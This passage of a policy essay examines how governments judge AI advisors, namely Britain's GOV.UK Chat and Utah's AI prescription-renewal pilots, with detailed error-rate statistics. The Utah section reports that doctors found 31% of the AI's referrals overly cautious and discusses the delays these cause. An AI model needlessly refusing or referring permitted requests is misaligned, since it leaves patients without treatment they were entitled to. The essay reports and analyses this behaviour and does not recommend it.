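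The Government Digital Service decided that this was good enough. It released the tool quietly in its app on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). They asked most often about tax, driving and benefits. If the pilot's rates applied to those questions, the tool gave about 1,300 inaccurate or incomplete answers.

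The Government Digital Service has been unusually open about its methods. Its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria, including factual accuracy, completeness and reliability, and reports that each new version had to improve on at least one without getting worse on the others. This rule improves the tool over time but doesn't establish when it is good enough to release, and the post gives no pass mark for any criterion. The government's AI Security Institute helped test the tool's safety, but the organisation that built the tool also judged whether it was accurate enough.

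An outside test in May was less favourable. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on behalf of taxpayers who can't afford advice, asked the chatbot common tax questions. One answer was that someone who gave a house to their sister would owe no capital gains tax, when they might. Another was that a person with a pension of £33,000 needn't repay their winter fuel payment, which is wrong if other income takes them above £35,000. That answer went on to suggest checking, but a reader could easily stop at "No". LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) suggests that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but cautions that the sample was small.

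The Government Digital Service says GOV.UK Chat "does not attempt to provide advice" and tells users to check the original guidance. Its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool "experimental" in August, three months after the launch. LITRG reminds taxpayers that they remain responsible for following the rules. British benefit claimants are in a similar position, because the government can recover overpaid Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, even when its own mistake caused the overpayment.

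### What agencies would have to publish

An agency could start by publishing its limit on false statements, and the name of whoever approved that limit, before it tests the advisor. The agency would need at least two numbers, one for how often the advisor may tell eligible people that they don't qualify and one for how often it may promise money that the law doesn't allow.

The agency would also have to publish real questions, with personal details removed, and the graded answers. Specialists from outside the agency should do some of the grading, since an agency that wrote a confusing rule may not notice that the answer is confusing too. SNAP already has auditors who could help. If a state graded 1,200 randomly chosen conversations a year and found errors in 5%, the true error rate would probably be within about 1.2 percentage points of that figure. The state would need larger samples to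 report separately on people with disabilities, irregular earnings or limited English. Where caseworkers use the chatbot, the auditors should grade what the caseworkers told claimants.

To find people the payment audit misses, the agency could ask chatbot users for permission to contact them later. A specialist could then check whether those the chatbot told they were ineligible, and who never applied, had qualified. The agency should also publish how many people the chatbot turned away without an answer and how many of those people reached a human.

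To find out whether the advisor makes claimants better off, the state could introduce it in randomly chosen counties first, then compare applications, successful appeals and overpayment debts with those in the other counties over the same months. This would avoid the comparison with the past that the Colorado trial showed to be misleading. Amanda Renteria, who runs the non-profit Code for America, told Axios that states should also watch for sharp drops in eligibility. For example, Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut home care hours, found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be.

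Agencies could also commit to cancelling debts and backdating claims when a saved conversation shows that their chatbot misled someone. For federal benefits, Congress would usually have to authorise this, as it did for people whom Social Security staff had misinformed. Each claimant would need a copy of the conversation, which LITRG now advises users to save with screenshots. This commitment would give the agency a reason to buy the 5-cent check, and the yearly cost of correcting the chatbot's mistakes would give the public another measure of how often it was wrong.

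## Utah's prescription pilot, where a state office, a medical board and a company disagreed

In Utah, a state office judged a private company's AI, whereas New York City and Britain's Government Digital Service judged their own chatbots. Most members of Utah's medical board wanted the office to suspend the AI. On 6 January 2026, the state announced that Doctronic, a New York health technology company, would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. It was the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system take part in renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

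The department's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the pilot. Utah's legislature created the office in 2024 and lets it temporarily suspend state rules for a particular AI product. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors. The medical board advises the division but has no vote on such agreements.

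### Three phases and no pass mark

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the pilot's terms. Despite the title, the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. Doctronic compares the label with Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions, and the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If its guidelines allow, the AI sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it abstains and refers the patient to a doctor. The AI may renew about 190 drugs, including blood thinners and antidepressants, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

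Review by doctors shrinks in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts differ on the first two phases. Medical Economics (2026) describes the first phase as 250 reviewed renewals in each class of drug, but the agreement counts 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case in that phase. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, reads the agreement the same way in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

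Doctronic's list has at least nine drug classes, so 250 reviews in each would have meant at least 2,250 before the AI issued any renewals by itself. If the requirement is instead 250 patients in total, divided evenly among nine classes, each class gets about 28. Even if all 28 renewals of, say, blood thinners were correct, the true error rate for that class could be as high as 10%.

The agreement doesn't specify an error rate that Doctronic must meet before doctors reduce their review. It lists benchmarks for each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no number for any of them. State officials later wrote that the AI must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two begins, which leaves the officials to decide what counts as consistent.

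The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did set numerical limits for its second pilot, which lets a company called Legion renew some psychiatric medicines. Doctors must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most 4 disagreements in the first phase and 9 in the second. The office could add similar limits to Doctronic's agreement, since the office's director can amend Doctronic's safety plan in writing after consulting the licensing division.

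### Four figures for agreement

In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's founders, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, were among the study's authors. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the results impressed the Department of Commerce.

The first five months of the pilot produced lower figures. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, before approving the other 9%. They judged 31% of the referrals overly cautious. For every 100 requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

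| What the AI did | What the first reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Needed more information | 6 |
| Referred the patient to a doctor | Referral was appropriate | 19 |
| Referred the patient to a doctor | Referral was overly cautious | 9 |

The AI and the first doctor therefore agreed on about 85 requests in 100. If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, a program that approved everything would have agreed with the doctor on about 74. The AI did better, so it was distinguishing between patients to some extent.

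The fourth figure, 97%, includes second opinions. When the first doctor wanted more information about a recommended renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. Because second doctors reviewed only cases that the first had not approved, their opinions could only raise the figure. If they had also reviewed the approved renewals and objected to 5% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the recommended renewals.

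Fierce Healthcare attributes the disputed cases to normal disagreement between reviewers, which is probably only part of the explanation. If the first doctors had objected more or less at random, the second doctors should have objected to about 9% of the disputed renewals, the rate at which doctors objected to renewals in general. They objected to about a third, so at least some of the objections seem to reflect a real gap in the AI's information. But the sample is small, because the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. The figures come from at most 250 patients, although some renewed several drugs.

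Even 97% would fall short of the 98% that the state required of Legion. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because Legion's AI handles a narrower range of drugs and the state may count its disagreements differently. But Utah evidently considered 98% a reasonable requirement for Legion, and it didn't publish a requirement for the other company.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

A doctor and an AI can agree and both be wrong, so a high agreement rate can easily hide mistakes, as the 500 urgent-care visits show. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits and differed in the other 95, but their treatment plans failed to match in only 4. They therefore chose matching treatments for different diagnoses in at least 91 visits. Urgent care is also a poor test of prescription renewals, where the main question is what has changed since the patient last saw a doctor.

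In the pilot, the reviewing doctors judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. Suppose the AI recommends 100 renewals but misses that four of the patients have developed kidney disease. A doctor who reads the AI's notes may approve all 100, making the agreement rate 100% even though 4% of the renewals are wrong. If a doctor instead asks for a blood test and it turns out normal, the agreement rate falls even though the AI made no mistake.

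Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals. Many renewals are borderline, like the slides of rat liver that Douglas described, and even an honest doctor has a reason to give the AI the benefit of the doubt when their employer wants to reach phase two. The state has also weakened one of the usual checks on doctors by agreeing not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for relying on the AI as the named prescriber, provided that the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient.

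The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If that is true, the AI may be about as good as a typical reviewer, which is close to the "median clinician" standard that the FDA is considering. Checking the claim requires second opinions on both disputed and undisputed cases, but the published figures describe them only for disputed cases.

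Perfect results in phase one wouldn't have proved much either. By the rule of three, 250 patients without an error would show with 95% confidence that the true error rate was below about 1.2%, which could still mean nearly 1,200 errors in 100,000 renewals. This estimate also assumes that the doctors notice every error and that later patients resemble the first 250, who chose to try a new service. If phase two were perfect as well, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%.

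The monthly samples in phase three are better for tracking common faults than for catching rare ones. If the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 5 are dangerous, a random 5% sample has about a 23% chance of including at least one of them. A 10% sample has a 41% chance.

### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that assessment, they said, a patient might stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the AI was in use. The parties had signed it more than ten weeks before the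 launch, and it included a promise to share the results with the board.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and reminded the board that its role was advisory. They also suggested that the board had bypassed the state's open meetings law by writing its letter outside a public meeting. They invited the board to review the pilot's data with them, including how often doctors agreed with the AI.

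The state had the better argument about suspension in April. A doctor was approving each renewal, so the added risk was probably small, and stopping the pilot would have stopped the collection of evidence. An earlier update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports no serious safety incidents. It rates the disagreements between doctors and the AI as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk, but Doctronic supplied those ratings. The board's argument is much stronger against moving to phase two, when patients could take a wrongly renewed drug before a doctor reviewed the decision.

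The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, focused on that move in a 25 June letter to the board. It wrote that agreement rates alone don't show that an AI is safe to use independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses important problems, contributes to medication errors, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or performs worse for underserved patients. The College also warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, could inflate the agreement rate. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) had already backed the board in May.

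### The state's argument from access

Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, told Fortune (2026) that she hoped the pilot would show where AI can lower costs and increase access in low-risk care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy developed this argument in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026). By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting may stop taking them. In the threshold formula, this harm from silence justifies a lower threshold for answering.

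The office also compared the AI with existing ways to renew prescriptions. Pharmacists in Utah can already supply emergency refills of many drugs without a doctor's approval. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met, and busy clinics often approve requests with little individual review. The office therefore argued that requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record would hold AI to a higher standard than several ordinary services. It recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and record the reason if a patient refused both.

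This comparison is fair for a patient who would otherwise get a hurried renewal from a stranger, but less fair for one whose own doctor would have checked their blood tests. The office admits that a patient's history matters most in long-term conditions, which are the ones Doctronic handles. It also cites as a safeguard that the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it asks for laboratory results before some renewals of blood thinners and for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

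The state had the legal authority to continue the pilot and did so, but doctors influenced the terms. After criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner. The later slides confirm that the state removed one drug and clarified the process for others. The office has since set up a working group with the medical board, Fierce Healthcare reports, and started an independent review of the company's data. The reviewers' findings don't appear to be public.

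The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. Patients keep their right to sue under the agreement, and Doctronic has insurance for malpractice by its AI, but it is uncertain whether patients would win. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't settled whether a company in this position has the responsibility a doctor normally would.

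### The company's plan to approve more

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many referrals its doctors had found overly cautious. Pavelle hopes to add more drugs later, possibly including injectable ones. They have a reasonable case, because an unnecessary referral delays treatment and takes up a doctor's time, but they also have a commercial interest in approving more.

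Tuning would move the cut-off between renewal and referral, probably for more patients than the company has in mind. Suppose a new setting turns 8 of the 9 overly cautious referrals in every 100 requests into renewals, along with 2 of the 19 appropriate ones. Renewals would rise from 72 to 82. At present, about 2 in every 100 requests end in a renewal that neither of two doctors would approve without more information. The new setting might double that to 4, although the company could truthfully report that it had eliminated most unnecessary referrals.

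The state and the company differ here too. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the office welcomed overcaution in a new system and said it wasn't "rushing" to reduce it. Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The agreement forbids Doctronic from adding drugs without permission. It also requires the AI to refer a patient when a case is complex or raises safety concerns, but it doesn't define the threshold any further.

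### The FDA and the newer pilots

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal law, which still binds Doctronic under the agreement, so the FDA could still object that the AI is an unauthorised medical device. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. That leaves the state in charge for now, but it doesn't mean the FDA has found the AI safe.

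In October 2026, Utah added three pilots. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that all three could eventually operate without human review. Nolla Health's AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne to adults who haven't had them before. August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for pelvic floor therapy. The last two pilots had not started by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

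Nolla's doctors approve every prescription in advance for only the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they check prescriptions daily after they are issued, and then they check a weekly sample. A hundred prescriptions without an error would show only that the error rate was below about 3%. A shorter first phase is defensible because a mistake with an acne cream will usually do less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner, though choosing a first treatment is arguably harder than renewing an old one. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, but this is another agreement rate reported by the company being judged. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA permission, and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all.

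The medical board has gained some influence over these later pilots. Nolla worked with the board before launching, and outside reviewers of new proposals now include members of the relevant boards (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Regulatory Relief Process*). The state has also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals. It announced outside evaluators along with the October pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic's agreement was due to end on 24 October 2026 unless the state granted the one permitted extension of up to a year.

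### Results that should change each side's mind

The medical board and the College should accept less review if independent doctors find that the AI makes serious errors no more often than ordinary clinics do. Those doctors would need patients' full medical records, and would judge renewals from both sources without knowing which were which. If serious errors are clearly more common among the AI's renewals, the state should keep requiring a doctor's approval, no matter how often Doctronic's doctors agree with the AI. If ordinary clinics make a serious error in 2% of renewals, researchers would usually need about 2,300 renewals from each source to detect that the AI's rate was only 1%. The first two phases cover 1,250 patients, so the state would probably have to extend them. It should also write down the acceptable error rate before anyone sees the results.

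The state's case depends on patients getting medicine they would otherwise have missed. The office acknowledged in its early update that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. To gather some, it could offer the service to a random half of the patients who ask to join and compare how many days each group goes without medicine. If the number is about the same for both groups, there is little reason to accept even a small added risk. If patients with access to the AI go without medicine for far fewer days, the board would have to weigh that benefit against any errors the independent doctors found.

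The most important evidence for the company is in the referrals that its doctors called overly cautious. Independent doctors could check each patient's records for an abnormal test, a hospital stay or a new diagnosis that the AI hadn't known about. Doctronic should leave the cut-off where it is if they found several, but finding none would be a good reason to approve more renewals. It should do so gradually, because a thousand requests would produce only about 87 such referrals, and finding no problems in 87 would show only that the underlying rate is below about 3.4%.
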